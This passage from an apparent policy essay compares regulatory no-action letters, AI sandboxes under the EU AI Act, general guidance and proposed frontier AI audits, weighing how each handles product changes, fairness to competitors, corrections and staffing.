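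The advertising ban would have been easier to enforce than a statute, because a company that broke it could lose the letter. The bureau still planned to publish each letter itself, along with the application, so the public would have learned of it from a document that included the limits. This largely solves selective disclosure, but a journalist could still shorten the letter to "CFPB backs lender".

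Read strictly, the rule about single firms means that a company with a genuinely new product gets no letter unless a competitor wants one too. A rival that wants to keep the newcomer out could decline the invitation. The newcomer would also have to reveal roughly what it was planning, although the bureau said it would protect confidential information.

The provision on changed products only partly solves the problem the bureau had with Upstart. The company is still the first to judge whether a change is material. The bureau expected to decide on modifications within 30 days of telling the applicant that the application was complete, so an overworked office could take much longer than 30 days in total without missing its target.

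It was never clear that many companies would want these letters. The letters granted under the previous policy had addressed only four products and services, according to a January 2025 article reprinted in Mayer Brown's *Navigating Complexity in US Consumer Financial Services*. The law firm was unsure that companies would see any value in a letter under the new restrictions. If a company loses interest because it can't advertise the letter, it wanted the letter for advertising, and the agency has lost little by turning it away. But the restrictions could also deter a company that wants legal certainty and can't plan around a letter that lasts two years.

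Nobody found out which effect was larger. On 12 May 2025, under new leadership, the bureau withdrew the policy and dozens of other guidance documents in a notice it called "not necessarily final". The policy had lasted 122 days, and an application filed on the first day would have spent 60 of them in public comment.

The notice in the Federal Register (2025) contains no criticism of the conditions themselves. The bureau's new leaders wanted to keep only guidance that was necessary and that reduced the burden on companies, and they were cutting back enforcement anyway. They also said no one had a strong claim to rely on the withdrawn documents, because "parties understand that guidance is generally non-binding". Banks and their lawyers probably do understand this, but the reactions to the Wi-Fi letter suggest that everyone else is much less likely to.

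This was the latest of several reversals. The bureau adopted its first policy in 2016, loosened it in 2018 and 2019, and rescinded it in 2022. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulatory Sandboxes at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2025) connects the shifts to changes of director and suggests that Congress could make such schemes more stable by putting them into law. The instability is itself harmful because a company that still mentions an old letter may be citing a policy that no longer exists.

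### Sandboxes that give feedback a fixed value

A sandbox law can instead specify what legal effect official feedback has, for whom and for what purpose. The bureau did this in a companion policy, which it withdrew on the same day. Under that policy, as quoted by Consumer Finance Monitor (2025), a company with a sandbox approval would have had a "safe harbor from liability under the relevant statute" for anything it did in good faith in line with the approval. Customers may notice only the word "approval", although a lawyer can tell from the policy's wording exactly which claims the approval blocks.

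Article 57 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives feedback less weight. It requires member states to set up AI sandboxes, alone or jointly. When a company leaves a sandbox, the authority writes an exit report on the company's activities there and their results. The company may use the report to help show that its system complies with the act, and the bodies that check compliance must take it "positively into account" to speed up their work to a reasonable extent.

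A company with an exit report must still go through whatever assessment the act requires, so the report is closer to a reference from a previous employer than to a certificate. Its main readers are specialists who know what a sandbox is and will see the whole document, so a misreading is much less likely than with a press release. A company that follows the trial plan and the authority's guidance in good faith is protected from fines under the act, but it remains liable if the trial harms someone.

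Two problems remain. The authority can publish the report only if the company agrees, so a company with a mediocre report could keep it private and still tell customers that it had completed an official EU sandbox. An assessor who must give an earlier report favourable weight may also check less carefully, as second inspectors did in laboratory experiments. Assessors could reduce this second risk by using the report only for matters that the sandbox tested.

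Taking part in two British schemes carries less legal weight. The Financial Conduct Authority's AI Live Testing helps financial firms test AI under real conditions, and the medicines regulator's AI Airlock does similar work on AI in medical devices. Neither replaces the ordinary rules, so a device that has been through the Airlock still has to meet the usual requirements before it goes on sale.

Utah and Texas go further and relax some of their rules. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy signs agreements with individual companies that reduce the companies' legal exposure during a test period. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, lets companies test AI systems for up to 36 months, during which the attorney general cannot pursue them for breaking waived rules. Admission to such a scheme means that fewer rules apply to the product,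 but a customer could easily take it as a sign that the product is safer than its competitors.

Sandboxes of all kinds also favour the companies inside them. The World Bank counted 73 financial technology sandboxes in 57 countries by 2020, and the Congressional Research Service notes that regulators usually run them one firm at a time. Participants get flexibility that their competitors lack, and may be able to shape later rules to suit themselves.

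### Three proposals

In January 2025, the CFPB's leaders wanted to keep individual letters but make them rare and strict. They thought a letter was worth the government's effort only if it helped a new product meet a real need, and that the agency must not favor some companies over others or appear to do so. The strongest reason to keep individual letters is that a company with a new product often has a question that no general document answers.

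Other proposals would give every company the same help. According to the Congressional Research Service, some people have proposed replacing the sandbox with a "beach", which would give legal protection to a whole type of product, whoever sells it. Others want regulators to offer informal guidance that reduces uncertainty without giving anyone immunity. If every company gets the same document, none can claim that officials singled it out.

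In May 2025, the CFPB's leaders argued that agencies had used general guidance to impose duties without the procedures the law requires, and that binding rules should come only from regulations or decisions in individual cases. This objection is weaker against a "beach" because a beach removes burdens.

General guidance can replace legal advice because many companies have the same legal question, but it can't replace AI test results, which are specific to each model. A developer can't learn from a general document that its own model gave useful help with a chemical weapon. A testing institute could publish what it has learned from many models, such as which kinds of safeguard tend to fail, but it would still have to discuss each model with its developer.

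*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 proposal with authors from universities, research groups and companies that evaluate AI, favours formal audits by private bodies. Auditors would check a developer's safety and security claims using confidential information, and assess its practices against relevant standards. The proposal does not call for an end to government testing, but it aims to keep the public from depending entirely on governments' expertise.

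Each audit would state its scope and one of four levels of assurance. At the lowest level, which the paper describes as the peak of current practice, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At the second, they see more confidential information and examine the company as a whole. At the highest, they could rule out significant deception by the company. The paper recommends the first level for advanced AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers, and says the top two are not yet feasible.

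Stating the level of assurance is clearly better than saying "tested by the government", which doesn't reveal how thorough the test was. But a scale can also mislead, as letter grades did in the FDA's experiment with food labels. Buyers might treat the lowest level as a pass, so someone should test the labels on buyers before auditors start using them.

As with website seals, whoever pays a private auditor has some influence over it. The proposal would require auditors to disclose financial ties and would stop companies from seeking out lenient auditors. It also calls for a body to audit the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees the accountants of listed American companies, and for urgent work on other ways to pay them.

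*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, Mingyan Liu's October 2026 proposal for the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, applies some of these ideas to the American executive order on AI. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard for a "covered frontier model" and decides which models meet it. Liu argues that this leaves no outside expert to catch mistakes, and proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, carry out the assessments while government agencies keep the final decision. The standards institute NIST would publish the criteria for the "trusted partners" who get early access.

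These centres don't depend on AI developers for money, which is an advantage over private auditors. But they depend on the government, so they would be less independent in a dispute between a developer and the administration. Liu concedes that another assessor would take extra time and resources, but considers this manageable because the centres already have secure buildings and technical staff. The assessments would still cover only hacking ability.

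### Changing models, competitors, corrections and staff

A letter that lapses when the product changes works reasonably well for a loan with fixed terms. But AI developers adjust their models, filters and instructions so often that a strict version of the rule would leave almost no valid letters, while a loose version would let the developer decide when a letter lapses. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a better rule, under which each finding would list the assumptions it depends on and lapse when an important one stopped being true. If a finding held only while the model had no access to the web, for example, a law firm that had connected the model to the web would know at once that the finding no longer applied. For changes that customers can't see, the proposal relies on automatic monitoring, which someone has to build and run.

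General guidance gives companies the most equal access. Inviting competitors, as the CFPB planned to, is practical when dozens of lenders face the same question, but harder when a handful of AI developers are each keeping an unreleased model secret. An institute could invite them to discuss a shared question, such as how to test a safeguard against requests for help with weapons, instead of their products. Audits may favour large companies, because if hospitals began to insist on them, a small developer with a safe product might lose sales because it couldn't afford one.

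None of the three proposals does much to correct other people's mistakes quickly. The CFPB promised to publish its reasons whenever it ended a letter, but did not promise to respond when a newspaper or a foreign agency misdescribed one. Audit reports could show clearly that a finding had lapsed, but customers would have to check them. Even if general guidance mentions no product, a company can still advertise that its model "follows AISI guidance". AISI would then have to check the claim, correct it or let it stand.

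The proposals also need very different amounts of work. Guidance is written once and then serves everyone. Under the CFPB's policy, a single topic would have required staff to contact competitors, read public comments, check the applicant's record and review later changes. In 2016 the bureau expected only one to three usable applications a year, according to its 2019 policy, so even a demanding procedure might have been manageable. An AI institute would face more requests, and they would arrive just before each launch.

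Audits could avoid the same trouble by examining a company's management and security, which change slowly, less often than its models. As an invented example, suppose five developers each release four major models a year, and a full audit takes one team six weeks. Auditing every release in full would take 5 × 4 × 6 = 120 team-weeks, or about two and a half teams working all year. If auditors instead spent six weeks a year on each company's management and security, and one week on each new release, they would need 30 + 20 = 50 team-weeks, or about one team. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes this kind of division, with periodic deep assessments and shorter reviews after major changes. The saving depends on a week being enough to find what is new in a model, and it may not be enough after a large jump in ability.

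The table compares the five approaches.

| Approach | When the product changes | Competitors | Correcting mistakes | Staff | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on claiming approval | Still applies, but doesn't reveal that a test is out of date | Same rule for all it covers | Stops companies' claims only, if enforced | Few, until a case arises | Decades of use; few known cases; no data on beliefs |
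| Individual letter with strict conditions | Lapses after a material change | Invited to apply | Agency publishes the end of a letter and its reasons | Many per letter | Withdrawn after four months |
| Sandbox with an exit report (Article 57) | The report describes the system as tested | Only participants get a report | Publication needs the company's consent | Many per participant | Too new to judge |
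| General guidance | Mostly unaffected | Equal by design | Agency may have to answer claims of compliance | Few per company | Long used for legal questions; can't replace a test |
| Formal audit with a stated level | Lapses when a listed assumption fails | Open to those who can pay | The report can show that a finding has lapsed | Many, mostly outside government | Lowest level exists; top two not yet feasible |
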